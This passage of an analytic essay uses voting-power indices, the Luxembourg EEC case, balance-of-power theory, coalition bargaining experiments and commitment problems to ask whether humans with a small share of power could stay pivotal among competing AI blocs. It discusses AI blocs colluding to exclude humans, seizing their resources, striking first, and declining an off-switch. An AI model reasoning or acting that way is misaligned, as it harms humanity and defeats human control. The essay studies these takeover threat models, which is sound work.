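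The number of AIs also matters. One participant in the debate found Drexler persuasive about large, carefully designed groups, but agreed with Yudkowsky about two unconstrained AIs, expecting collusion to become almost certain as they grew more capable. Such collusion would weaken humans' position in the 49–49–2 world, where they look strongest on the power indices.

### What exclusion depends on

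Humans would be dispensable only if the blocs preferred a shared victory over humans to the chance of defeating each other with human help. They might not if their goals were nearly opposite, or if one of them expected to lose everything once the humans were gone. The blocs would also need a way to trust each other that humans can't use, such as reading each other's code or enforcing treaties better than people do. Without it, an AI would be as wary of another AI as of humans, and more afraid of it.

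B must also be able to match whatever the humans offer A. If the humans control something that neither bloc can replace, A can't get it by talking to B more often. And the blocs must lose less by removing the humans than by leaving them a share, counting both the damage from a fight and the loss of the work people were still doing for them.

Finally, the case requires that no AI strong enough to affect the outcome cares about humans even slightly. Yudkowsky himself told D'Angelo that an AI with any noticeable concern for humans could copy their minds before killing their bodies and, with a trivial share of its resources, give the copies a million years of happy life on a computer the size of a basketball. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks nobody knows how to give an AI even that much concern.

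## When a small share of power counts for nothing

Some of this disagreement is about facts that nobody can check yet, such as whether AIs could rely on each other's code. Another part is about arithmetic, since it is often hard to tell just by looking at the voting weights whether a small player is pivotal or null. Luxembourg is the standard example in the literature on voting power.

### Luxembourg and the other five

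From 1958 to 1972, the six members of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, took many joint decisions by weighted vote in the Council of Ministers. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Every country except Luxembourg had an even number of votes, so any group of the others had an even total. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible.

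Felsenthal and Machover count how often each country would get its way if all six voted at random. France, Germany and Italy each get their way in 42 of the 64 possible combinations of yes and no votes, Belgium and the Netherlands each in 38, and Luxembourg in 32. Luxembourg's figure is exactly half, as it is for any null player.

The trouble was how Luxembourg's single vote combined with the quota, more than the fact that it had only one. If the quota had been 9, a bare majority, Luxembourg would have cast the deciding vote whenever two large countries opposed the third together with Belgium and the Netherlands, because each side would have had eight votes. Its Shapley–Shubik index would have been 0.10, although it had only 6 per cent of the votes. Among quotas from 9 to 17, only the odd ones would have given Luxembourg any power.

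*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* argues that even the real rules didn't leave the country powerless. Twelve votes were enough only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. In other weighted votes, the 12 votes also had to come from at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them, so they needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. That is the only losing coalition Luxembourg could turn into a winning one, and its index under this rule is 1/60. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965, and some decisions, such as constitutional measures, always required unanimity.

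Luxembourg could also gain power by voting together with its neighbours. It had been in an economic union with Belgium since 1922, and in 1958 the two countries signed a treaty with the Netherlands for a union of all three, together known as Benelux. Suppose the three first settled their position by majority vote, with one vote each, and then cast their five Council votes together. The Council would then have four players with 5, 4, 4 and 4 votes, and any three of them would reach 12. Luxembourg would score 0.10, the same as Belgium and the Netherlands, because its vote inside Benelux could decide where all five votes went.

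The alliance may have weakened Luxembourg's partners. On the Shapley–Shubik index, Belgium and the Netherlands fall from 0.15 each without the alliance to 0.10 each with it, while the three large countries stay at 0.23. Luxembourg's gain therefore comes entirely from its two partners. But on the Banzhaf index, the partners stay at 3/16, Luxembourg rises from zero to 3/16, and the large countries rise from 5/16 to 3/8. So the alliance appears to hurt Belgium and the Netherlands if the Council is dividing a fixed prize, but it doesn't hurt them if they care about how often their own vote decides the outcome.

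In either case, Belgium and the Netherlands didn't need Luxembourg's vote. They could have cast their four votes together, and any three of the four resulting large players would still have reached 12 without a fifth vote from Luxembourg. Luxembourg's 0.10 depended on its neighbours choosing to give it a say, for reasons such as their long economic partnership. An AI bloc could likewise give humans a say in its internal decisions, but humans with no power of their own would have nothing to threaten it with if it refused.

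A country can also be useful without having much weight. When France began boycotting the Council in 1965, Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, used his good relations with the other governments to keep them talking. He chaired the meetings that ended the crisis in 1966 and proposed a compromise under which negotiations would continue until everyone could accept the result if a decision threatened a country's vital interests. This gave each country an informal veto just after the formal one had expired, so the voting rule that made Luxembourg a null player was rarely applied on its own.

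Mediation of this kind depends on the larger players wanting an agreement and accepting the mediator. In some models of bargaining, a null player can also gain influence through the right to make proposals. If delay hurts the other players, they may accept a null player's proposal rather than wait for the next one. AI blocs in a hurry might accept human proposals for the same reason, but only if humans were still part of the negotiations.

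### A test with two camps

The Luxembourg example suggests a general test for humans among AI blocs. The test and the figures for AI blocs below are simple arithmetic based on the definitions of weight and quota, and do not come from any published study.

Let the total weight be 1 and the humans' share be h, and divide the blocs into two camps with weights S and T, where S is at least as large as T. The humans matter in this division only if the larger camp doesn't already have a majority, so S must be at most one half. Since S, T and h add up to 1, that is the same as saying that S is at most T + h. This gives the test:

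**Humans are not a null player exactly when some division of the blocs into two camps has S − T ≤ h.**

Humans can affect the outcome only if the AI blocs can split into two camps whose gap is no larger than the human share. If the gap is smaller than that share, either camp wins with the humans' help. If it equals the human share, as with weights of 50, 48 and 2, only the larger camp can win with them. If every division leaves a wider gap, one camp always has a majority on its own and the humans never affect the outcome.

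If the blocs are equal and there is an even number of them, they can form two equal camps, so the gap is zero and any human share is enough, however small. With an odd number n, one camp must have at least one extra bloc, so the humans need at least as much weight as one bloc, which is a share of at least 1/(n + 1).

| Number of equal blocs | Smallest gap, if humans have 2 per cent | Humans' Shapley–Shubik index | Human share needed to matter |
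|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | any |
| 3 | 32.7 | 0 | 25 per cent |
| 4 | 0 | 1/5 | any |
| 5 | 19.6 | 0 | 16.7 per cent |
| 20 | 0 | 1/21 | any |
| 21 | 4.7 | 0 | 4.5 per cent |

When the number of equal blocs is even, humans with a small share of the weight are pivotal if exactly half of the blocs have joined before them. With four blocs, this means the humans join third out of five, which happens in one ordering out of five. They therefore score the same as each bloc, and would do so even with a thousandth of 1 per cent of the weight. If a fifth equal bloc is added, their score falls to zero.

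When the number of blocs is odd, the humans' score jumps just as abruptly, but at a much higher share. With three equal blocs and 24 per cent for the humans, any two blocs have a majority, so the humans score zero. At 26 per cent, the humans and any one bloc outweigh the other two, and the humans score one half.

Blocs are unlikely to be exactly equal, and when they differ, their number matters less than whether they can form balanced camps. If three blocs have 49, 25 and 24 units, humans with 2 units are in a good position because the largest bloc exactly balances the other two. The humans score 1/6, the same as each of the two smaller blocs.

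Humans would have no power among five equal blocs, but they would have some if the blocs held 26, 23, 20, 17 and 12 units. The two largest blocs would have 49 units together, as would the other three, so the humans could give either side a majority. Their index would be 1/30, or about 3 per cent. If the third and fourth blocs each lost one unit to the two largest, the weights would become 27, 24, 19, 16 and 12. The two largest would then have a majority of 51 units without the humans. No other division would be close enough for the humans to tip, so their index would fall to zero although their own share hadn't changed.

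Having more blocs makes complete powerlessness less likely, provided the blocs differ in size. Five blocs can form two camps in 15 ways, and twenty can do so in 524,287. With twenty, at least one division will almost certainly leave a gap of less than two points between the camps. But the humans will be decisive in only a small fraction of the divisions, and their power index will usually be close to their share of the weight. Luxembourg had similar luck. Felsenthal and Machover note that it was the only existing member whose voting power rose when new countries joined, in 1973, 1981 and 1995, though they attribute this mostly to blunders in allocating the votes.

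The test shows only whether a close division is possible. If the blocs that would have to join forces are bitter enemies, or those that would have to oppose each other always agree, the humans may never get to use their position.

Raising the quota can increase or reduce the humans' power. The humans matter exactly when some group of blocs falls short of the quota by no more than the humans' weight, h. Suppose two blocs have weights of 49 each and the humans have 2. Either bloc reaches only 51 with the humans, while the two blocs reach 98 together, so the humans are a null player at any quota above 51 and up to 98. Above 98, all three players have a veto.

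With three equal blocs, a quota of two thirds has the opposite effect. Two blocs together have 65.3 units, short of the 66.7 they need, and the humans' 2 units make up the difference. The humans' index rises from zero to 1/4. The game has the same structure as the Council with Benelux voting as one, where any three of the four players win.

If people still had a say in the rules of a council of AI blocs, a fixed number of votes would protect them poorly, because a merger between two blocs or a small change in the quota could make those votes worthless. A rule that a minimum number of members must agree would be somewhat safer, as it was for Luxembourg, and a veto would be safer still. Any of these would work only if the blocs kept obeying the rules once they were strong enough to ignore them.

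### When the strong can take what the weak have

Luxembourg kept its territory and its seat even when its vote didn't count, but a weak state surrounded by stronger ones can lose much more. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) asked which distributions of power would leave every state safe without a world government. In their theory, leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Before joining an attack or an alliance, they consider the situation it would leave them in.

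The theory distinguishes system stability, in which no state is in danger of disappearing, from resource stability, in which no state is in danger of losing any resources either. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) calls a system with resource stability "frozen" because its distribution of power cannot change.

Under the central theorem, all states are safe only if each belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, where winning means having more than half of all resources. A state that belongs to none is a null player, so a system that contains one is not safe for everyone. A state that others need for some majority can answer a threat by offering to join one of the attackers against the other. A null player can't make that offer, so the stronger states can divide its resources among themselves.

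Suppose five states have 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, so that a majority requires more than 150. The state with 120 and one of those with 50 plan to attack the last state and divide its 40 units. The largest can take at most 30 of them without passing 150. Its partner won't let it take more, because a state with a majority could attack its partner and everyone else.

The threatened state can therefore offer the largest 30 units before the attack starts. That is as much as the largest could have gained by fighting, and it brings the largest to exactly half. The system is then frozen, because neither the largest state nor the other four combined can defeat the other side, and none of the four will help the largest gain more, since a single extra unit would give it a majority. The threatened state has lost three quarters of its units but survives with 10.

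Now take four states with 100, 100, 90 and 10 units. The total is again 300, but any two of the first three states have a majority without the fourth. When those three split into two camps as evenly as possible, the gap is 90 units, so the fourth state's 10 units can't close it and the state fails the two-camps test. It can't secure its safety by giving units to one of the largest states either, because that state would need another 50 to reach half. The other three can divide its 10 units without any of them coming close to a majority, so none of them has a reason to protect it.

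A player with 10 units is eliminated in one case and survives in the other. Suppose two AI blocs hold 49 units each and humans hold 2. The humans could give one unit to either bloc, bringing it to 50, and safely keep the other. They would have to do this before the blocs attacked, because the blocs could otherwise take one unit each and stop at 50–50. If there were three equal blocs instead, the humans' 2 units would be too few, since they would need to give one bloc more than 17.

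Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, found a similar way for weak states to survive. If two states attack a third, the victim can resist one and let the other take its resources. As the unresisted attacker grows, its partner has good reason to change sides and stop it. How much the victim keeps depends on how quickly attackers can absorb what they seize and how quickly states can redirect their forces. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example of this problem between allies.

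A victim can buy off one attacker with a gift, but Wagner notes that this works only if the transfer is complete before the other attacker can respond. Otherwise, the attacker left out can make a better offer and join the victim against its former partner. For humans, the speed of the transfer would depend on what they were giving away. They could transfer control of money or software in seconds, but handing over a chip factory might take months, which would give the other bloc time to react.

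In Wagner's model, systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and conflicts of interest make them more stable. This supports the hope that rivalry between AIs would protect humans. But he also finds that states may become less safe if they get better at making binding agreements. Weak states survive partly because their attackers can't trust each other to divide the spoils as agreed. If AI blocs could bind themselves to a fair division, as Yudkowsky expects, that protection would disappear even if the blocs remained rivals.

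### Safety without an enforcer

The question of enforcement led to a later version of the theory. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) modelled states that maximise a resource and have no outside authority to enforce their agreements, so a state keeps a promise only when doing so is in its interest. They concluded that all states can be secure in at least one such world, "albeit an abstract one".

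A 1994 paper extended this model to alliances, which it defined as groups of states that follow a policy of collective security towards each other but not towards outsiders. It found that some minimal winning coalitions can't form alliances, and that alliances among smaller states can be stable. A place in a minimal winning coalition is therefore worth less than it appears from the weights. An AI bloc with 49 units and humans with 2 together have a majority on paper, but they can use it only if each has reason to stand by the other after their first success. That depends largely on whether they can believe each other's promises.

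In other models, weak states are less likely to join forces. The political scientist Robert Powell studied how three states choose sides and found no general tendency to unite against a threat. An AI bloc that expects its rival to win may prefer to join the rival, whatever the humans offer.

### Force has no exact quota

All these results depend on a sharp boundary between winning and losing. A parliament can enforce such a boundary, and some computer networks settle disputes by a majority of computing power, but in a war the side with slightly more weapons or chips may still lose. Even Van Belle, who set out to test the theory, wrote that formal models need "precise and certain contexts". He used a seven-player Internet simulation as a step towards the complexity of real politics.

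Economists often model a fight by making the odds of victory depend on the ratio of the two sides' strengths. In the simplest version, a side with twice the strength has odds of two to one. If strength matters more, the odds might follow the cube of the ratio, and the same side would have odds of eight to one. The table shows how much a side's chance of winning rises if the humans add their 2 units to it rather than to its opponent. In the case with three equal blocs, two fight the third.

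| How strength affects the outcome | Two equal blocs | Three equal blocs, two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Odds equal the ratio of strengths | 2 points | 2 points |
| Odds equal the cube of the ratio | 6 points | 2.7 points |
| The larger side always wins | 100 points | 0 points |

The bottom row shows the case the power indices assume, in which the humans always decide the outcome when there are two blocs but never when there are three. In the top row, the humans shift the odds by two points in both cases, which is exactly their share of the weight. The middle row keeps some of the difference between two and three blocs, but the humans are far from deciding every outcome with two and have some power with three.

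Uncertainty about the weights has a similar effect, even if the quota is exact. Suppose blocs A and B are on opposite sides and have 98 units between them, and the best estimate is 49 each. The humans then appear to be decisive. But if A could have anything from 39 to 59 units, with every value equally likely, the humans are decisive only if A has between 48 and 50, which has a one in ten chance. Now suppose the best estimate for A is 55, with a range from 45 to 65. By that estimate the humans are a null player, but their chance of being decisive is again one in ten.

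AI blocs would struggle to estimate their own weights much more accurately than this. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but it isn't clear how much of it offsets a given number of drones or a better algorithm. The blocs would also have good reasons to hide what they had. This uncertainty makes both a score of exactly zero and a score of one third less plausible for a small human share.

The lack of a sharp boundary also weakens the protection the theory offers to weak states. In the five-state example, nobody would help the largest state pass 150 units, because that would put everyone else at its mercy. Without such a threshold, letting a rival take a little more is much less dangerous. Suppose B seizes the humans' 2 units, so that it has 51 and A has 49. If the odds equal the ratio of strengths, A's chance of winning a later fight falls from 50 to 49 per cent. A might well accept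 that rather than go to war for the humans, perhaps in return for a concession from B on some other matter.

Unequal growth can also stop a small share from being decisive. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, in their 1989 book on the balance of power, added it to the theory, along with preventive war, the cost of war and geography. In the world with 49, 49 and 2 units, bloc A gains a majority by itself once it has grown by just over 4 per cent while the others stand still. That might take a state a year or more, but it could take weeks for AI blocs that are quickly adding chips and improving their own software, so humans might stop being decisive before they finished negotiating. B would foresee this, and might attack A before A grew too strong, or seize the humans' share to keep up.

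## Whether being needed earns more than a proportional share

Being pivotal gives humans bargaining power, but it doesn't determine how large a share of the gains they get. The American sociologist William Gamson argued in 1961 that people who enter a coalition expect each partner to demand a share of the gains in proportion to the resources it brings. A player with a choice of partners will then prefer the winning coalition with the smallest total resources, because its own contribution earns the largest share in that coalition. Political scientists have found proportional shares so regularly in the division of cabinet posts that they call the pattern Gamson's law.

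If the law held for two blocs with 49 units each and humans with 2, one of the blocs would ally with the humans and leave them 2/51 of the gains, or about 4 per cent. But each partner would lose without the other. One might expect partners who need each other equally to split the gains evenly, which would give the humans almost thirteen times as much.

### Proposals and demands

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn specified a bargaining procedure that ends the cycle of better offers among three players. A player chosen at random proposes a division of the prize, and all the players vote on it. If a majority accepts, the division takes effect. If not, a proposer is again chosen at random, and this repeats until a proposal passes.

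Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004), in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, apply the model to three players of whom any two have a majority. In the simplest version, each player is equally likely to propose and delay costs nothing. The solution then follows in a few steps:

1. Before chance picks a proposer, all three players are in the same position, so each can expect a third of the prize on average.
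2. A player who helps to reject a proposal returns to that position, and will therefore accept any offer of at least a third.
3. The proposer needs only one other vote. It offers a third to one player and nothing to the other, and keeps two thirds.

Each player proposes a third of the time and then gets two thirds, and is the chosen partner another third of the time and then gets one third. The average share is therefore 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3, which agrees with the first step. This result assumes that players bargain the same way in every round, whatever happened before. Without that assumption, many other divisions are possible.

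Massimo Morelli proposed a different procedure in 1999, called demand bargaining, in which the players take turns stating the share they want. A majority can close the deal as soon as its members' demands fit within the prize. Suppose bloc A demands 60 per cent and names the humans to speak next. The humans can accept the remaining 40, but they can also demand slightly less than 60. Bloc B would then rather join the humans than A, and A would get nothing. A can avoid this only by demanding half, so the model predicts an even split.

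| Theory | Humans' share if A makes the first move | Humans' share if the humans make the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Gamson's law | 4 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Demand bargaining | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Baron–Ferejohn | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |

In a real negotiation, humans with 2 per cent of the weight might propose less often than the blocs. Suppose each player's chance of proposing equals its share of the weight, so the humans propose one time in fifty. If the players lose nothing by delaying, the humans still get a third whenever a bloc picks them as its partner. If they would accept less than the rival bloc, both blocs would always choose them, and the humans could then hold out for more.

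This protection fails when delay greatly shrinks the prize. The figures here come from solving the model for weights of 49, 49 and 2, not from a published study. If each rejected proposal destroys a tenth of the prize, the humans will accept about 9 per cent. If they can never propose a split themselves, they will accept almost nothing, because refusing only brings them the same offer later, for a smaller prize. Humans who negotiate slowly with hurried blocs would be much closer to the second case than to the even split.

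### Partners without a substitute

With weights of 50, 48 and 2, B and the humans compete to be A's partner. If the humans ask for 20 per cent, B can offer to join for 10, the humans can go down to 5, and so on until A keeps nearly everything. The humans are still pivotal, but they could earn less than the 4 per cent that Gamson's law would give them. A habit of proportional division would therefore help them in this case, though it would greatly reduce their share if the weights were 49, 49 and 2.

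Hostility between the blocs increases the humans' share. Suppose A and B have 49 units each but would never ally with one another. Each can then win only with the humans, so the blocs bid against each other for their support. If A offers the humans half the prize, B would rather offer 60 per cent than get nothing, and in theory the humans end up with almost all of it. This is the most profitable form of Simmel's laughing third party. It is also precarious, because a bloc that expects to keep so little from a deal with the humans has more reason to try to seize their 2 units, or to overcome its dislike of the other bloc.

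### What parties receive in government

Coalition cabinets offer a large body of evidence on how partners divide a prize. Browne and Franklin (1973), in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies*, compared each party's share of its coalition's seats with its share of the ministries. They used 324 cases, each one party in one government, from thirteen countries since the Second World War. The two shares matched closely. The smallest parties' share of ministries was about 1 percentage point higher than their share of seats, while the very largest parties' share was about 6 points lower.

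The bias was stronger in coalitions with few members and tended to reverse in those with many. Radical and liberal parties, such as West Germany's Free Democrats, were often small parties in coalitions with few members. On average, they received a bonus of about one ministry in twenty.

Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues found a larger bonus in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, a 2003 working paper that became a journal article in 2005. They used 682 observations of parties in government, from 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. When they repeated the older kind of analysis, a junior partner's predicted share of the posts was 8 per cent plus 0.79 times its share of the coalition's seats. A partner with 2 of the coalition's 51 seats would get 11 per cent of the posts, nearly three times its proportional share. The two estimates differ partly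 because Browne and Franklin predicted seats from ministries instead of ministries from seats.

Much of this bonus may arise because a ministry can't be divided. The average cabinet in the later study had 15 posts, so a party that received just one had almost 7 per cent of them. Computing power and money can be divided much more finely, so a bloc could give humans exactly 4 per cent.

Counting posts also treats a junior ministry as equal to the office of prime minister. In 2001, Paul Warwick and James Druckman weighted posts by importance, using rankings from an earlier survey, and found that the party forming the government did noticeably better than a simple count suggests. The title of a later paper of theirs describes the link between seats and posts as "very strong but puzzling". *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries* (Bucur, 2016) reports that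 both small and large parties tend to get their fair share once the importance of posts is taken into account. *Allocating Coalition Payoffs by Conventional Norm* (Browne and Frendreis, 1980) reached a similar conclusion from 132 European governments between 1945 and 1978, but found that small parties sometimes received more than their share.

### Seats or bargaining strength

Seats are a poor measure of how much a party is needed, so Ansolabehere and colleagues replaced them with voting weights, the smallest whole numbers that leave the list of winning coalitions unchanged. Four parties with 6, 5, 5 and 1 seats have voting weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0, because any two of the first three have a majority and the last party never changes whether a coalition wins. Similarly, weights of 49, 49 and 2 become 1, 1 and 1.

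In the Baron–Ferejohn model, two players with a voting weight of 1 can replace one player with a weight of 2, so competition should give the larger player twice as large a share for joining a coalition. *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2005) shows that each player's expected share is proportional to its voting weight, except that players with low weights may expect more when there are many players with high weights. This expected share is an average over all possible proposers. Once a proposer is chosen at random, it gets far more than its coalition partners.

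The cabinet data support part of this. Junior partners received about 1.1 percentage points of the cabinet posts for each percentage point of the parliament's voting weight they held, while the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts 1 and demand bargaining predicts about 2. The party that formed the government received a bonus of 15 percentage points, or about two posts in an average cabinet. The bonus rises to 25 points if the prime minister counts as three ministers. Both are well below the 45 points that the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts.

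The sample has 36 parliaments in which any two of three parties could govern, the closest parallel to the 49–49–2 world. In these, the party that formed the government took 63 per cent of the posts on average, close to the two thirds in the Baron–Ferejohn model. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that Gamson's law fails here, but they interpret the law as a division by voting weight, which would mean an even split. Gamson himself wrote about the resources that partners contribute, which most later researchers have measured by seats.

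On that older reading, the 63 per cent is much weaker evidence. The three parties held an average of 44, 39 and 12 per cent of the seats. Dividing posts by seats would give the largest party 53 per cent of them in a coalition with the second party and 79 per cent in one with the third, so a mixture of the two coalitions could easily average 63. Across the whole sample, seats also predict the division better than voting weights do. When the study measures both as shares of the entire parliament, seats account for 78 per cent of the variation in posts and voting weights for 72. This comparison is discouraging for humans who are badly needed but bring little.

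Small parties rarely got the right to propose, either. Of those 36 governments, the largest party formed 26, the second largest formed nine, and the smallest formed one. So even if the Baron–Ferejohn model is right about cabinets, a small party can usually hope only for the partner's third, rather than the proposer's two thirds.

### An experiment with 45, 45 and 9 votes

In a laboratory, researchers can change how many votes a player holds without changing how much the others need that player. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) did this with the Baron–Ferejohn rules in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*. Groups of three students divided $30. In one version each student had 33 votes, and in another two students had 45 votes and the third had 9. Any two students could pass a proposal in both versions. The students played ten rounds in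 changing groups and were paid for one round chosen at random. Some returned for a second session.

Gamson's law predicts that a student with 45 votes will ally with the one who has 9 and keep 83 per cent. Among the returning students, proposers with 45 votes kept only 57 per cent in two-player coalitions. They gave 42 per cent to a partner with 9 votes and 43 per cent to a partner with 45. In the version with equal votes, proposers kept 55 per cent, so holding five times as many votes as the smallest player made hardly any difference. The students with 45 votes did include the smallest player more often than each other, in 77 against 47 per cent of cases. (These add up to more than 100 because some proposals paid all three players.)

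The proposers also kept less than the two thirds that the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts, because the other players often voted down proposals near that division. They did so even though accepting would have paid them as much as they could expect from another round. Given how often this happened, the proposers did about as well as they could by offering more. The voters cared mostly about their own share and little about how much the proposer kept or whether the third player got anything.

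Fréchette and colleagues (2004) then tested demand bargaining with a $50 prize and three players holding two, two and one votes. When the students kept whatever they won, returning players in two-player coalitions averaged 49 per cent of the prize if they had one vote and 50 per cent if they had two. To give proportional division a better chance, the researchers then paid students with two votes only half of what they won, as if each had to share it with a follower. Equal pay per head now required a player with two votes to win twice as much as a player with one, which is also the split Gamson's law predicts.

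At first this had some effect. New players with one vote averaged 42 per cent, and more than half received a share closer to Gamson's one third than to one half. Among returning players the average rose to 46 per cent, and in the last five rounds nobody received a share closer to one third. The players seem to have learned that having one vote didn't make them weaker.

These experiments are the best evidence that humans could earn much more than 4 per cent, but they were small, with only about fifteen returning students in each version of demand bargaining. The computer carried out every agreement, so a student who had promised 42 per cent to a partner couldn't take it back after winning. The student with 9 votes also had no reason to fear the others outside the game.

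### Why cabinet records cannot settle the question

The students ignored the number of votes almost completely once they had some practice, while parties appear to follow it closely. Parliaments may work differently, or the usual statistics may be unable to tell the theories apart. Fréchette and colleagues tested the second explanation by analysing their laboratory results as if they were cabinet data.

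They pooled the results of the game with equal votes and the game in which larger players had to share their winnings. The standard method compares each partner's share of the prize with its share of the coalition's votes. By that method, an extra percentage point of votes brought 0.58 points of the prize, which made Gamson's law look better than demand bargaining. But the method takes the coalition as given, so it doesn't test Gamson's prediction that a large player will always choose the smallest partner available. The researchers therefore counted a partner's votes as zero if, under Gamson's law, that partner would not have been chosen. The 0.58 then fell to 0.16, and demand bargaining fitted the data much better.

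The parties' bargaining procedure is just as hard to infer from the results. In *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (2005), Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli found that players respond less to differences between the Baron–Ferejohn and demand-bargaining rules than the theories predict. When they applied the regressions used for cabinet data to their five-player games, the results were similar under both sets of rules and resembled those from real governments. Cabinet records can therefore show that shares rise with seats without showing which kind of bargaining produced those shares.

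### Whether blocs would have reasons to divide in proportion

Researchers have focused more on measuring the pattern than on explaining it. More than thirty years after Browne and Franklin's article, Bäck, Persson and Meier (2009) noted in *Party Size and Portfolio Payoffs* that few had asked what mechanism produces the pattern. Several explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for AI blocs.

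One explanation for proportional shares is that party leaders have to keep their followers loyal. A party with 200 members of parliament has more people hoping for office than a party with 20, and a leader who gave half the posts to the smaller party might face a revolt. The experiment with shared winnings gives this some support, although the effect shrank with practice. A bloc of AI systems that pursue one goal and act as one player would have no such followers to satisfy. Human negotiators would, and this could help them bargain. If they could show that their people would reject 4 per cent but accept 30, the bloc might have to give them 30, unless it could keep more by making a deal with its rival.

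Voters may also give parties a reason to divide ministries proportionally, since they can easily count ministries and may regard a proportional division as fair. A party with a stronger bargaining position could still take its extra reward in policy or in other things that few voters notice, and the cabinet data would then understate what being needed is worth. AI blocs may have no voters to impress, and would then have less reason to disguise an unequal bargain. They might still use proportional division if they had learned the norm from human writing, which is one reason to study how current AI agents bargain.

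Proportional division also saves time, because parties that expect to negotiate after every election can use a rule everyone already knows and avoid a long quarrel. A leader who exploits a partner today may also need that partner again in four years. Blocs that met often over many disputes could develop a similar habit with each other, but the humans would benefit only if the blocs extended it to them. If the coalition's victory would leave A with no serious rival, A would not need partners again. It could agree before the fight to give the humans half, then have little reason to give them even 4 per cent afterwards.

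## Whether AIs could rely on human promises

In the bargaining experiments, a computer paid out whatever the players had agreed. Nobody could enforce an alliance between humans and an AI bloc that way. Before allying with humans instead of its rival, a bloc would want to know whether the humans would support it during the fight and let it keep its winnings afterwards.

### Why deals fail between parties who both want them

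The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war is destructive and some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. He found that leaders may bluff about their strength to get better terms, and misjudge each other as a result. They may also see that one side will later gain by breaking the deal, so its promise can't be trusted now. This second obstacle, called a commitment problem, can arise even between parties who understand each other perfectly.

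Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the usual response to a betrayal is to retaliate at the next meeting, and here the victim would be dead.

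The problem gets worse as the advantage of striking first grows. Suppose bloc A would win a war 70 per cent of the time if it attacked and 40 per cent if its opponent did, and war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. A will attack unless peace gives it at least 60 per cent of the prize, and its opponent will attack unless it gets at least 50, so no division can satisfy both. In Fearon's model this happens whenever the gap between A's two chances of winning (here 30 points) exceeds the combined cost of war (here 20).

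Growth can have the same effect. For example, humans might have a 70 per cent chance of defeating an AI bloc this year, but only 30 per cent in any later year. Both sides value each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's, so permanent control of everything is worth ten years' income. A war would cost the humans one year's income.

If the humans fight now, they can expect 6 (70 per cent of 10, minus 1). A later war would be worth only 2 to them, so from next year the bloc can prevent one by giving them a fifth of the income. Even if the bloc also gave them all of the first year's income, peace would be worth only 2.8 to them, so they attack. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave the humans 65 per cent, but the bloc can't credibly offer it because it would have no reason to keep paying once it was stronger.

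The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this problem would be unusually severe between AI and humanity. AI abilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and may grow faster if AIs improve themselves. Humans therefore can't trust AIs to keep a bargain made today. The same growth makes human promises less believable, because it gives humans a reason to attack while they still can. An AI that sees this may decide to attack first.

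Goldstein is writing about AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. Humans with 2 units out of 100 couldn't defeat either bloc, but they could change sides. If they have promised to support A and then see that A will soon have a majority without them, they should join B while their 2 units can still affect the outcome. A can foresee this, so it has reason to doubt their promise.

Some bargains would change which side is stronger. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch for AI systems and a right for AIs to improve themselves. Fearon gives a human example from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to help defend Leningrad. The Finns feared, among other things, that he would use the islands to press them for more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. An AI bloc would be in Finland's position if humans asked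 it to accept an off-switch and promised never to use it.

An off-switch is also hard to share. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are commitment problems too. The parties could avoid the damage of a war by tossing a coin for the prize, but the loser would then have a reason to fight anyway.

### Programs that read each other

AI blocs would have the same problems with each other, so Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligences would cooperate among themselves but not with humans depends on a solution that humans can't use. The best-developed candidate is program equilibrium. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits a 1988 article by Howard with introducing the idea, and Tennenholtz formalized it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

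His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For two blocs, cooperating might mean leaving each other's data centres alone. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. If they play only once and no court can punish a cheat, an ordinary promise to cooperate doesn't change this result.

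In Tennenholtz's model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program and chooses the player's move. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

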